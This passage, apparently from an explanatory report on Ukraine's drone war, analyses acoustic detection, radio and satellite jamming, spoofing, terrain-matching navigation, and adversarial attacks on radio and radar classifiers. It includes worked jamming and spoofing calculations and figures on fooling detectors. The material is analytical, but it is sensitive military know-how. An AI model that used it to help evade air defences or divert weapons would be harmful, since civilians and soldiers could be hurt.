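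The published evidence concerns interception, and no source gives the microphones' detection rate by altitude or engine type. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new drone outruns old Shahed by four times*, Colonel Artem Skurativskyi, a Ukrainian air defence officer, said that mobile fire groups had performed excellently against ordinary Shaheds but were "of little effect" against the jet-powered ones. He added that the jet drone is easy to detect on radar and that its hot engine makes it vulnerable to shoulder-fired missiles. As with altitude, Russia weakens the cheap defence but makes its drones easier targets for the expensive ones.

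### New places, new microphones

Experiments give a better idea of how acoustic detectors fail, if the test scores are reliable. Researchers often cut long recordings into clips and split the clips at random between training and testing. A model can then score well by recognising the background hiss of a recording it trained on.

In *EchoHawk*, Shulman (2026) measured this effect in a public collection whose 1,332 drone files came from only 257 recording sessions. When files from the same session appeared in both the training and test sets, a simple classifier detected 93.7 per cent of the drone clips at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. When all files from a session were kept in the same set, it detected 87.5 per cent, so its misses roughly doubled. A neural network fell only from 97.9 to 96.8 per cent. The task was easy for both, because the non-drone sounds were mostly speech and everyday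 noises rather than engines.

Even a clean split between training and test recordings doesn't reproduce battlefield conditions. In *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026) used Zvook's recordings to test detectors for small drones. Soldiers listen for these drones with microphones about a metre above the ground. The training recordings came from field trials away from combat. The researchers tuned their models on winter recordings, some from combat zones, and tested them on spring recordings from new places at the front.

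| Model | Recordings | Drone clips found | Share of reports that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zvook's existing model | Winter | 94% | 99% |
| Zvook's existing model | Spring, combat only | 60% | 82% |
| Best new combination | Winter | 97% | 99% |
| Best new combination | Spring, combat only | 74% | 93% |

Zvook's existing model lost a third of its detections without any known Russian countermeasure. The researchers' analysis suggests that the drones' sound changed little between seasons, while the background noise at ground level changed a lot. The loss is much worse than anything reported for the 3 per cent episode, but it comes from single clips of small drones, not from Shaheds passing a whole network of microphones.

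Vilhurin and colleagues also found that a model can learn a new sound from few examples. With 441 clips of small drones, about an hour of sound, the best combination found 70 per cent of the small drones in the spring test. With ten times as many clips, it found 74 per cent. But the 441 clips were useful only alongside some 65,000 recordings from Zvook's towers. A simpler model trained on the ground microphones alone found about 10 per cent. Sky Fortress already had a large library of other sounds, so it could plausibly have recovered from a changed engine note after a few raids.

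Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage (2026), in *Improving Acoustic Drone Detection Generalization Through Pretraining and Data Augmentation*, tested unfamiliar equipment more directly. They set the threshold so that 1 per cent of familiar background clips caused a false alarm. Their detector found 92 per cent of one-second drone clips from familiar microphones, but 82.5 per cent of clips from other microphones, places and drones. Starting with a model already trained on general sounds helped most, and simulating different microphones during training also helped. Shifting the pitch of the drone sounds in training by up to five semitones, equivalent to turning the rotors about a third faster, made a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The unfamiliar recordings may not have differed much in pitch, so this result is weak evidence of how well such training would prepare a model for an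 altered Shahed.

Reuter and colleagues point out that at the 1 per cent setting, the detector would raise about 36 false one-second alarms an hour, so a system would have to combine several seconds of sound or check with another sensor before alerting anyone. Chainsaws and washing machines set off the detector in about 16 per cent of clips, and insects in 14 per cent.

Small drones are much quieter than Shaheds. Reuter and colleagues' detector picked up the drone in 99 per cent of clips within 50 metres, about half at 100 to 150 metres, and almost none beyond. Listening for two seconds instead of one raised the figure at 100 to 150 metres to 68 per cent. Zvook claims a range of 150 to 450 metres for its small-drone sensor, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Acoustic Detector for FPV Drones*. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 450 metres in 16 seconds, so the sensor gives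 little warning. It may still be useful against fibre-optic drones, which radio receivers can't detect.

### Loudspeakers and decoys

An enemy could also add sound instead of removing it. In *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Localization*, Shor, Baskin and Bronstein (2025) attacked a model that works out a drone's position in a room from the noise of the drone's own rotors. They computed a hostile sound using full access to the model. In simulated indoor spaces, playing it from one loudspeaker raised the position error from about 5 to 37 per cent of the scale they used.

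Their defence brought the error back below 6 per cent. The drone changes the timing of its rotors in a known way, which changes its own sound but not the loudspeaker's, so software can separate the two. A listening network can't use this defence because it doesn't control the enemy's rotors. But the attack would be hard to adapt for use against such a network. The experiment concerned navigation rather than detection, and an attacker would need a loudspeaker near each microphone, and probably a copy of the network's model.

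Zvook's developers considered a cruder method they called "parrots", which uses extra noise to draw attention away from the real source. They thought Russia couldn't use it because the microphones are on Ukrainian territory. That is a good argument against loudspeakers on the ground, which also couldn't produce a track moving across the country at a Shahed's speed, but it doesn't rule out flying decoys.

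Russia sends decoy drones alongside its Shaheds. In May 2025 a Ukrainian air force spokesman said that the military could identify both by sound, according to Breaking Defense. A Ukrainian colonel showed The Economist spectrograms in which similar drones had distinct signatures. Neither gave an error rate. NSATU's *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), from the NATO command that coordinates aid to Ukraine, lists physical decoys as a weakness of acoustic networks but cites no case in which one worked.

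The simplest way to make a decoy sound like a Shahed would be to give it the same engine and propeller, but that would reduce the savings that make decoys worthwhile. A small flying loudspeaker might be cheaper, but it would have to keep up with a Shahed and be loud enough to imitate a piston engine from kilometres away. Vilhurin and colleagues name sound mimicry as a threat but did not test it.

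## Jamming radio links and satellite navigation, and the move to onboard vision

Both armies interfere with each other's radio signals every day. An ordinary attack drone needs commands from its pilot, and a long-range drone needs signals from navigation satellites to calculate its position. Jammers can block both. Developers on both sides have responded by using a camera and a computer on the drone for more of the steering and navigation.

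### Why distance matters so much

A receiver picks up the wanted signal and the interference together, and jamming works when the interference is too strong for the receiver to separate them. What counts is the ratio of the two powers at the receiver. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so in open air the ratio at the drone is

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_J}{P_S}\left(\frac{d_S}{d_J}\right)^2$$

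Here $P_J$ and $P_S$ are the powers that the jammer and the pilot's transmitter send toward the drone, and $d_J$ and $d_S$ are their distances from it. Suppose a pilot with a 1-watt transmitter attacks a vehicle 10 kilometres away that has a 10-watt jammer on its roof.

| Distance from pilot | Distance from jammer | Jamming power relative to the pilot's signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 9 km | 0.12 times |
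| 5 km | 5 km | 10 times |
| 8 km | 2 km | 160 times |
| 9 km | 1 km | 810 times |
| 9.5 km | 0.5 km | 3,600 times |

A radio that needs the pilot's signal to be at least as strong as the interference would fail 7.6 kilometres from the vehicle. Better radios spread the signal over many frequencies or hop between them. One that could tolerate interference 100 times stronger than the signal would work until the drone was 2.4 kilometres from the vehicle.

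The drone's video travels from the drone to the pilot, so whether it gets through depends on the ratio of signal to jamming at the pilot's receiver. That receiver stays 10 kilometres from the jammer throughout the flight. The pilot can therefore still have a clear picture from a drone that no longer responds to commands.

Satellite navigation is much easier to jam. The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres up, and each signal reaches the ground with a power of about $10^{-16}$ watts. A 10-watt jammer 10 kilometres away delivers roughly 200,000 times as much. Receivers have a copy of the code in the satellite signal, which lets them extract it from interference thousands of times stronger. But this jammer would still defeat a receiver that tolerated interference 10,000 times stronger than the signal, out to about 45 kilometres, unless hills or the curve of the Earth blocked the jamming.

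### How spoofing moves a drone

A satellite receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is slightly wrong, so the measured distance to satellite $i$ is

$$\rho_i = \lVert x - s_i \rVert + c\,b$$

where $x$ is the receiver's position, $s_i$ the satellite's position, $c$ the speed of light and $b$ the clock error. Three coordinates and one clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

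A spoofer transmits imitations of these signals with altered timing. A shift of one microsecond changes a measured distance by 300 metres. Delaying every signal equally would only make the receiver's clock appear fast, so the spoofer must use different delays that all fit the same false position. The false signals must also be stronger than the real ones, but usually only a few times stronger, so a spoofer can use much less power than a jammer.

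Suppose a drone is flying south toward a depot while a spoofer makes its satellite position drift east by one metre per second. The autopilot corrects by steering west. After 20 minutes the drone is 1.2 kilometres west of its route, although its calculated position is exactly on course. A slow drift is harder to detect than a sudden jump, because a jump of a kilometre in one second would not match the readings from the drone's motion sensors.

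Ukraine has used jamming and spoofing against Russia's Shahed-type drones, which Russia calls Gerans. Published accounts of the contest in 2026 are mostly about jamming.

### From 16 antenna elements to 32

Russia has mainly countered satellite navigation jamming with antennas made of several small elements. A jammer's signal reaches each element at a slightly different time. A processor adjusts the timing and strength of each element's output before adding them together, so that the jammer's signal cancels out. Satellite signals are weaker than the receiver's own electrical noise, so anything strong is almost certainly interference. The processor can therefore choose the settings that let the least total power through, without using the jammer's location.

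In theory, an antenna with $N$ elements can cancel interference from $N-1$ directions. If it removed 99.9 per cent of a jammer's power, the jammer's reach in the earlier example would shrink from 45 kilometres to 1.4. The defender can respond by jamming from more directions than the antenna can cancel.

On 30 September 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, the radio specialist who examined the V2Us, published photographs of a 32-element antenna from a crashed Geran-4. Earlier Russian drones had antennas with at most 16 elements, according to The Insider's *New anti-jamming antenna on Russian Geran-4 drone resembles design by Chinese company* (2026). Less than three weeks before, *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (Mukhina, 2026) had reported that 20-element antennas were expected in September. CSIS (2026) says in a brief on the Geran that Russia's cycle of combat testing and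 production changes takes weeks rather than years.

Earlier in 2026, two employees of the Chinese antenna maker Harxon had already told The Insider that the company was developing a 32-element antenna. The Insider found that the one from the Geran-4 closely resembled Harxon's designs and bore markings that pointed to Alabuga, the industrial zone where Russia builds Gerans. Harxon has said that a person identified in the investigation as its employee did not work for it and was acting privately. The Insider disputes this.

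Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's president, said in *В "Шахедах" обнаружили новые антенны против РЭБ* (Соцкова, 2026) that Ukraine had notionally needed 16 sources of interference around a Shahed at all times and now needed twice as many. This fits the theory, in which an antenna with 16 elements can cancel interference from 15 directions and one with 32 can cancel it from 31. In November, *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (Livingstone, 2026) attributed the same estimate of roughly twice as many jammers per upgraded drone to intelligence officials and experts.

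The estimate is a rule of thumb. Jammers in nearly the same direction count as one, and an antenna that divides its elements between frequency bands can cancel fewer jammers in each band. "Per drone" is also a little misleading, because one jammer interferes with every drone in range, so a raid of 100 drones doesn't require 100 times as many jammers. Rather than add jammers, Ukraine could double the power of its existing ones, which would extend their reach by 41 per cent and double the area each one covers. Where the terrain allowed, twice as many jammers would then reach any given drone.

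Either way, the expense falls on Ukraine, whose jamming network has to cover the whole country. Antennas with more elements are bulkier and cost more, but Beskrestnov thinks Russia can add elements more easily than Ukraine can add jamming sites. Russia also seems willing to pay for them in quantity. *Russia is upgrading Kometa antennas to 16, 20, and 32 elements* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that Russia had ordered more than 100,000 of the jam-resistant Kometa navigation modules.

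### Live control over Kyiv

Russia has also tried flying drones without satellite navigation. Рожик (2026), in *Не реагирует на РЭБ*, relays Beskrestnov's account of how this happened over Kyiv. After years of attacks, Ukraine had built up enough jamming around the capital to deny drones satellite navigation. Russia then turned to live radio control, with operators steering drones at bridges, warehouses and petrol stations. Ukraine added a second layer of jamming against the control link. A drone that loses the link circles in search of a signal, which gives mobile air defence crews more time to shoot it down.

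The control link uses mesh modems, which pass signals from one modem to the next. In October, Beskrestnov said that Russia might have hidden mesh repeaters in Kyiv. Nearby repeaters would make the link harder to jam. A repeater 2 kilometres from a drone delivers 10,000 times as much power to it as the same transmitter would from 200 kilometres away, so Ukraine's jammers would have to be far stronger or much closer to drown it out.

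Jamming also endangers people on the ground. A disoriented drone still carries its warhead when it comes down, and Beskrestnov has said that jammed drones over Kyiv attack practically at random.

At about the same time, Russia improved the Gerans' inertial navigation, in which motion sensors track each turn and change of speed from a known starting point. In late summer 2026, a new module called MOKH began to appear in the drones' wreckage. It connects to two extra sensors, one in each wing. A Ukrainian intelligence officer quoted in Militarnyi's *New MOKH Module for Autonomous Navigation Appears in Geran Drones* (2026) said the three measuring points make flight without satellites more accurate. Jamming doesn't affect these sensors, but small errors in their measurements add up over a long flight, so the drone needs another way to check its position.

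### Steering by pictures of the ground

The newest Gerans can make that check with a camera system, Susanin, which compares the ground below with terrain images loaded before launch. Militarnyi's *Russian Forces Begin Using New Geran-5 Version With Autonomous Optical Navigation* (2026) described it on 27 September, when no Ukrainian official had confirmed it. Ukraine's military intelligence published details on 5 October, according to NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation*. Russia was pursuing Susanin and the 32-element antenna at the same time, and both became public in the same fortnight.

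A system of this kind slides the camera picture across the stored image and calculates how well the two agree at each position. A common measure is the correlation

$$C(u) = \frac{\sum_k (I_k-\bar I)\,(M_{k+u}-\bar M_u)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (I_k-\bar I)^2\,\sum_k (M_{k+u}-\bar M_u)^2}}$$

where $I_k$ is the brightness of pixel $k$ in the camera picture, $M_{k+u}$ is the brightness of the matching pixel when the picture is shifted by $u$, and the bars denote averages. A perfect match gives 1. Subtracting the averages means that an overall change in brightness, as when a cloud covers the sun, does little harm. The shift with the highest score gives the drone's position, and the autopilot corrects its course.

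Matching camera images to stored images of the terrain requires no satellite signal, radio link or trained model. American Tomahawk missiles used a version called DSMAC long before modern neural networks. Beskrestnov told NV that for basic orientation "ordinary terrain images from Google are sufficient", so Ukraine can't stop Russia from getting the reference images. He said Russia had already used similar technology on the smaller Molniya, V2U and Lancet drones.

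The usefulness of Russia's jamming-resistant Susanin navigation system varies with the landscape, according to *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia's Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation* (Kryzhanivska, 2026), which relies partly on Russian Telegram channels.

| Terrain | What Susanin can use | Role in navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | Straight lines and sharp contrasts | Corrects the course |
| Plains | Roads, power lines, riverbeds | Corrects the course |
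| Hills | Landmarks that relief and shadows make harder to read | Mainly a backup |
| Water, steppe, desert | Very little, and glare is common | Corrections only at the edges, if at all |

The drone looks for matches at planned checkpoints. If it finds none, it flies on to the next checkpoint by inertial navigation. Suppose, for illustration, that its inertial error grows by 2 per cent of the distance flown and the checkpoints are 50 kilometres apart. When it reaches a checkpoint, the drone could be a kilometre from its estimated position, so the software has to search at least that far in every direction. If fog hides that checkpoint, the possible error at the next one is 2 kilometres and the search area is four times as large. A larger area takes longer to search and contains more places that resemble the right one.

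Jamming is still useful against a drone with Susanin. Kryzhanivska notes that satellite signals, when available, narrow the area the software has to search. Jamming removes that help, which matters most when poor visibility has already made the drone miss a few checkpoints.

Russian sources claim accuracy within a few metres. Beskrestnov said in early December that the system was still in field tests, imperfect and inaccurate. Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts, and neither has published a count of hits and misses. The Russian claim is most plausible for a drone that has just found a good match over a city in daylight, and much less plausible for one that has crossed 100 kilometres of steppe.

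### Holding on to a chosen target

Image-based navigation brings a drone to a set of coordinates, which is enough to hit a fixed target such as a bridge or a warehouse. A truck may have moved since its coordinates were recorded, so a drone needs a pilot or onboard target lock to hit it.

Target lock begins when a person or a detector chooses the target. The software then searches each new video frame, near the target's last position, for the patch that best matches the target's appearance in earlier frames. It updates its record of what the target looks like and steers the drone to keep the patch in the centre of the picture. Some systems also run a detector during tracking, which can find the target again if the software loses it. Once locked on, the drone needs neither the pilot's commands nor a video link, so the jammer on the vehicle's roof can't stop it by blocking them.

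The pilot has to choose the target before the link fails, so recognition range matters a great deal. In the worked example, the 10-watt jammer cut off the tolerant radio at 2.4 kilometres. CSIS's earlier study of Ukraine's AI-enabled drones gave an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat, so the pilot would lose control 1.4 kilometres before the drone could lock on. Against a 1-watt jammer, the link would last until about 900 metres from the vehicle, just long enough to lock on.

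A stronger jammer can therefore defeat target lock by breaking the link before the target is recognisable. An attacker can respond with a better lens, a more jam-resistant radio, or software that picks targets by itself, as the V2U seems to do.

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, including on the last approach to the target, raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. It adds that a target takes one or two such drones instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a hit takes about eight drones on average at a success rate of 12 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent. At those rates, a drone with the software could cost six times as much as one without it and still be slightly cheaper per hit.

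The success rates come from interviews with officials and manufacturers, not from published trials. Ukrainian forces also expected a strike to land within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a specific point on the target, so some of the successes may be near misses. Resisting jamming accounts for only part of the improvement. CSIS also credits the software with making up for unskilled pilots, who can learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day. A unit with excellent pilots and little jamming should expect a smaller gain. An improvement is believable, since a drone that loses contact with its pilot in the last kilometre usually misses, but 70 to 80 per cent is not a reliable forecast for a particular unit.

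### A cable instead of a camera

Fibre-optic drones solve the same problem without recognition software. A spool on the drone pays out a glass fibre, which carries video to the pilot and commands back as pulses of light. Radio interference doesn't affect light in a fibre, and the drone transmits nothing that a radio receiver could detect. The pilot keeps a clear picture until impact and can change targets or call off the attack.

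The cable has drawbacks too. The spool uses weight that could go to explosives or a larger battery, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range. Each drone also needs its own pilot for the whole flight. Cables can't protect long-range drones such as the Geran from jamming, because those drones could not trail a fibre for hundreds of kilometres. At short range, many soldiers seem to prefer cabled drones, judging by how heavily Ukraine's National Guard now relies on them.

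### Clouds, darkness, smoke and glare

A drone that navigates by camera needs a view of the ground. Kryzhanivska writes that fog, heavy rain, haze and darkness sharply reduce Susanin's effectiveness. Russia can fly its drones above 3 kilometres, out of reach of the microphones and most gun crews, but any cloud beneath them then hides the landmarks. If they fly below the cloud, they can use their cameras again, but the crews can shoot at them.

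Russia sends many of its drones at night, but Susanin is designed mainly for daytime use. The Geran-5 that Ukraine's intelligence service examined had a camera that records two bands of light, which might help at night if one of them is infrared. Lit roads also make good landmarks. *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* (Stanovych, 2026) reports a presidential adviser's warning that if camera-guided drones attack in large numbers at night, Ukraine may have to turn off lights, starting with roads and highways. The adviser also said that Russia is studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field, which would work in the dark and through cloud.

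New buildings, floods and cleared forests can make a stored image out of date, and so can snow, which can cover a whole region in a night. Russia can load newer pictures, so these changes protect a place only until somebody photographs it again. Deliberately altering the landscape along a route of several hundred kilometres would hardly be worth the effort, but camouflage around the target might spoil the final correction.

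Smoke is more practical for hiding a single target. If every 10 metres of smoke halves the contrast that reaches the camera, 30 metres leaves an eighth of it. The smoke has to be in place at the right moment, and a wind of 5 metres per second carries it 300 metres in a minute. Smoke also protects a moving vehicle better than a parked one, because a weapon that loses sight of a parked truck can still hit it by steering at its last known position. Thermal cameras can often see through ordinary smoke, so a crew facing them needs smoke that also blocks infrared.

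A bright light aimed at the lens can overload the camera's pixels, and light scattered inside the lens spreads the glare over the rest of the picture. Unlike a radio jammer, the light has to be in the camera's field of view. It would have to be almost beneath the drone's route to dazzle Susanin's downward-facing camera. A lamp on a vehicle would be in view of an attacking drone's camera, but it would also make the vehicle easier to spot, and the software might steer toward the light. A laser works from farther away but has to stay aimed at a small, fast-moving lens. There seem to be no public figures from the war on how often smoke or dazzling has saved a target.

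Decoys can work even in perfect visibility. CSIS says that recognition software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, but that the models need constant new data to stay accurate. Target lock makes decoys more dangerous in one respect, because the pilot may have to commit to a target from far away, when a decoy is most convincing. With the 30-degree lens from the earlier examples, a six-metre vehicle spans about 14 pixels at 1 kilometre and more than 140 at 100 metres. A pilot who locks on at 1 kilometre and then loses the link can't turn away when the plywood becomes obvious, as a pilot with a fibre-optic cable still could.

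## Deceiving models that read radar and radio signals

An ordinary attack drone transmits video throughout its flight, and a receiver on the ground can detect that transmission before anyone sees the drone. Radar can find drones that transmit nothing, and radar on aircraft and satellites can find vehicles at night and through cloud. Machine-learning models can interpret all these signals. An enemy can hide from such a model, send it a convincing fake, or exploit weaknesses in the model.

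### What the models recognise

A radio receiver measures the incoming wave millions of times a second. Software can turn the measurements into a spectrogram, as acoustic networks do with sound. A detector then draws a box around each burst and names the type of drone. Other models work out the modulation, the way a transmitter varies its wave to carry data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, call this a core technology for monitoring the radio spectrum. A jammer can use such a model to transmit only when the right kind of signal appears. Fingerprinting models identify an individual transmitter by tiny manufacturing flaws that distort its wave.

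Radar models can help to tell drones from birds. The two can return equally strong echoes, according to *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026), but a drone's propellers move differently from a bird's wings. An object approaching a radar at speed $v$ raises the frequency of the echo by

$$f = \frac{2v}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the radar's wavelength. With a 3-centimetre wave, a drone approaching at 15 metres per second shifts its echo by 1,000 hertz. The tips of a 24-centimetre propeller turning 6,000 times a minute move at about 75 metres per second, which adds faint shifts of up to 5,000 hertz in both directions. A bird's wings move far more slowly and produce a narrower spread. Engineers call this pattern micro-Doppler.

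*μDopplerTag* (2026) describes stickers on a drone's blades that create an artificial micro-Doppler radar signature, meant to let a neural network identify cooperating drones. The same idea might also disguise one drone as another, but that is only a guess.

Radar can also produce pictures. In synthetic aperture radar (SAR), an aircraft or satellite transmits pulses along its path, and a computer combines the echoes as if one very long antenna had received them. Metal edges and corners show up as bright points. A model can identify a vehicle from the pattern of these points and the shadow behind it.

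### Noise, imitation and computed disturbances

Plain noise works whether or not the receiver uses a model. As with jamming control links, the noise only has to be strong enough at the receiver.

Imitation is a form of spoofing. A transmitter on the ground can replay a drone's recorded video signal when no drone is there. Against radar, a device can record a pulse and send back a copy one microsecond late, which creates a false target 150 metres behind the device. In both cases, the model may be working perfectly. The false signal needs roughly the same power as a real one.

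A disturbance computed to exploit a model's weak points can be much weaker, at least in theory. The principle is the same as for patches on vehicles, but the attacker changes a wave instead of a printed pattern. As with small changes to an image, a disturbance of size $\varepsilon$ in the most damaging direction lowers the score by about $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$, where $\lVert g \rVert$ is the model's overall sensitivity. If the model reads the signal as $n$ numbers, random noise of the same size typically changes the score by only

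$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert}{\sqrt{n}}$$

To do the same damage, the noise needs $\sqrt n$ times the amplitude and therefore $n$ times the power. A common test collection stores each signal as 2,048 numbers, so a computed disturbance could work with about 1/2,000 of the power that noise needs. This best case for the attacker requires knowing both the model and the signal exactly.

### What has to be right when the disturbance arrives

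The path between the attacker and the receiver, which engineers call the channel, weakens the disturbance and shifts its phase (the position of its peaks and troughs). If a fraction $a$ of the amplitude arrives and the phase is off by an angle $\varphi$, the effect on the score becomes about

$$a\,\cos\varphi\;\,\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert$$

A phase error of 90 degrees makes the disturbance ineffective, and an error of 180 degrees makes the target easier to recognise. A 2.4-gigahertz wave is 12.5 centimetres long, so misjudging the distance by about 6 centimetres is enough to reverse the effect. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers that distance in 3 milliseconds. *Intelligent Disruption* (2026) also warns that the attacker's channel changes quickly when targets move. Mounting the transmitter on the drone avoids much of this problem, because the disturbance and the drone's own signal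 then travel almost the same path.

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) simulated attacks on modulation classifiers in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*. Low-power attacks failed when the attacker ignored the channel, and an attack computed for one receiver did not fool a receiver in a different place. One transmission could fool several receivers, but only if the attacker accounted for all their channels. An army with several listening posts therefore has some protection even if every post runs the same model.

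Timing matters too, because a disturbance that arrives late lines up with the wrong part of the signal. Many papers assume perfect timing. One is *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026), which studies models that decode messages and presents its result as a weakness in the model, not a workable attack over the air. In other simulations of model-based radios, *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) reports that timing errors, fading and longer distances affected the attack's strength but did not eliminate it.

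An attacker who can't know the timing or phase can compute one "universal" disturbance that works reasonably well across many signals, delays and phases. It fits each signal less well, so it needs more power.

### Fooling a fingerprinting model in software

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, compared disturbances tailored to each transmission with noise and with a single disturbance used for every transmission. They recorded ten small commercial transmitters in an office from two metres away and trained models to tell them apart. One model identified 97.6 per cent of the transmissions correctly. Tailored disturbances with a thousandth of the signal's power cut this to 5.2 per cent, while noise of the same power made almost no difference.

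Making the model attribute transmissions to a particular device took much more power. An attack with a thousandth of the signal's power succeeded for 21 per cent of transmissions, rising to 72 per cent at about three thousandths and 99 per cent at about a third. Avoiding recognition is therefore much easier than passing as a friendly radio.

A separate disturbance for each transmission, at a ten-thousandth of the signal's power, fooled two other types of model almost every time. A universal disturbance at the same power fooled one about 80 per cent of the time and the other about 60 per cent. The universal disturbance still worked when the attacker had limited knowledge. In the most demanding test, Ma and colleagues computed it using different transmitters and a different model, and it still fooled the target model on 81.7 per cent of transmissions.

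However, they added the disturbances in software to the processed spectrogram, just before it entered the model, rather than transmitting them. An enemy without access to the receiver would have to find a radio wave that produced the same change after processing. The strongest universal disturbances also made the model attribute every transmission to the same device, so an operator monitoring ten radios would probably notice that the model identified only one.

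### Over the air, at a few metres

Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, sent disturbed signals between real radios 1.2 to 4.9 metres apart. The attack on a modulation classifier stayed almost as effective across that range, while noise of equal power had little effect. A normal receiver could still decode the message. They suggest that one drone in a swarm could therefore transmit a disturbance that protects all the others without cutting their links.

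In the experiment, a cable synchronised the radios' clocks, but an attacker could not connect a cable to an enemy receiver. The disturbance was only moderately less effective when it came from a separate, unsynchronised transmitter.

More recently, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, trained five detectors on spectrograms of radio signals from four types of drone. They computed a universal disturbance to hide one type, the Mavic 2 Zoom, without hiding the other three. They computed it on surrogates of the same five designs, trained on a separate share of the recordings. The disturbance reached the receiver at about a tenth of the power of the drone's signal. The table shows the share of signals each detector missed at 7 metres.

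| Detector | Mavic 2 Zoom, no attack | Mavic 2 Zoom, attack | Other drones, no attack | Other drones, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.0% | 100% | 2.1% | 6.7% |
| YOLOv8 | 1.3% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 13.6% |
| YOLOv9 | 9.6% | 100% | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| YOLOv11 | 3.0% | 100% | 12.3% | 18.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 7.6% | 87.5% | 11.0% | 3.3% |

Results at 3 and 5 metres were similar, although YOLOv9 missed only 71.5 per cent at 3 metres. The detectors still found most of the other drones' signals, so the disturbance wasn't just drowning out the whole band. Gazit and colleagues don't report testing equal-power noise over the air, but it had almost no effect in their digital tests.

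Oddly, the attack looks weaker in the digital tests, where it cut the detectors' average precision for the Mavic 2 Zoom from 90–98 to 23–54 out of 100. The tests used different measures, which may explain much of the gap. Average precision gives some credit for low-scoring detections, whereas the over-the-air test counted every score below 0.4 as a miss. If many of the hidden signals scored 0.2 or 0.3, the detector's owner could recover some of them by lowering the threshold.

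The digital tests also suggest that the Mavic 2 Zoom was a favourable case for the method. With the Mavic Pro, the same method barely affected the models, leaving YOLOv5 at 90 and Faster R-CNN at 92. Gazit and colleagues published over-the-air results only for the Mavic 2 Zoom.

The conditions in this experiment were very different from those on a battlefield. The drones sat idle in an office, and the target drone stayed on a fixed channel. Distance may be the biggest difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that at 100 metres a drone's signal is 1,000 times as strong as the receiver's background noise, and the disturbance is 100 times as strong as the noise. At a kilometre, both are 100 times weaker. The signal is still ten times as strong as the noise, so a detector might find it, but the disturbance is only as strong as the noise. Sandler and colleagues found in simulation that enough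 noise could completely remove the effect of a universal disturbance.

There seems to be no public evidence that either army in Ukraine has fooled a radio or radar model with a computed disturbance. Such a case could be secret. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), which attacks models that identify types of radar jamming, uses simulated signals because real military recordings are classified. The armies may also have had little reason to try, because there are much simpler ways to evade a radio detector.

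### Naming a vehicle by the ground around it

Models that read radar images can fail badly without any attack. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested a model on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles from the 1990s. The model named the vehicle correctly in 99.1 per cent of the test images. After Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, and retrained the model, it still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time. The training and test images of each vehicle showed the same ground, so the model could learn to recognise the ground instead.

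Shaya repeated the test on ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle.

| Test images | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

In new scenes, the model did better when the background was hidden. A model already trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more and scored only 16.8 per cent in new scenes. Accuracy also depended on the viewing angle. It averaged 57 per cent when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest angle in training, and 26 per cent when the gap was 45 degrees.

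An army could therefore make its vehicles harder for the enemy's model to identify by parking them on ground absent from the model's training data, though its crews would not know which ground that was. These results also make it hard to judge attacks on radar models. If a model recognises a vehicle partly by the field it stands in, an attack that fools it may not fool a model that has learned the vehicle's shape.

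### Reflectors that confuse a radar model

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated an attack with corner reflectors, which are metal plates joined at right angles that send a radar beam back toward its source. A program chose where to put four 30-centimetre reflectors on and around a vehicle and which way to turn them. Lemeire and colleagues calculated the echoes and added them to MSTAR images taken from all sides. The main model they attacked was 99.6 per cent accurate beforehand.

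| Simulated reflectors | Share of images that fooled the model |
|---|---|
| Four, placed at random | 7.4% |
| Three, placed by the program | 40.7% |
| Four, placed by the program | 69.1% |
| Eight, placed by the program | 82.2% |

The random placement is a useful control because it shows that four bright spots alone are not enough. But the program had full access to the model. When Lemeire and colleagues tried the reflectors on models the program had not used, the results ranged from better to much worse.

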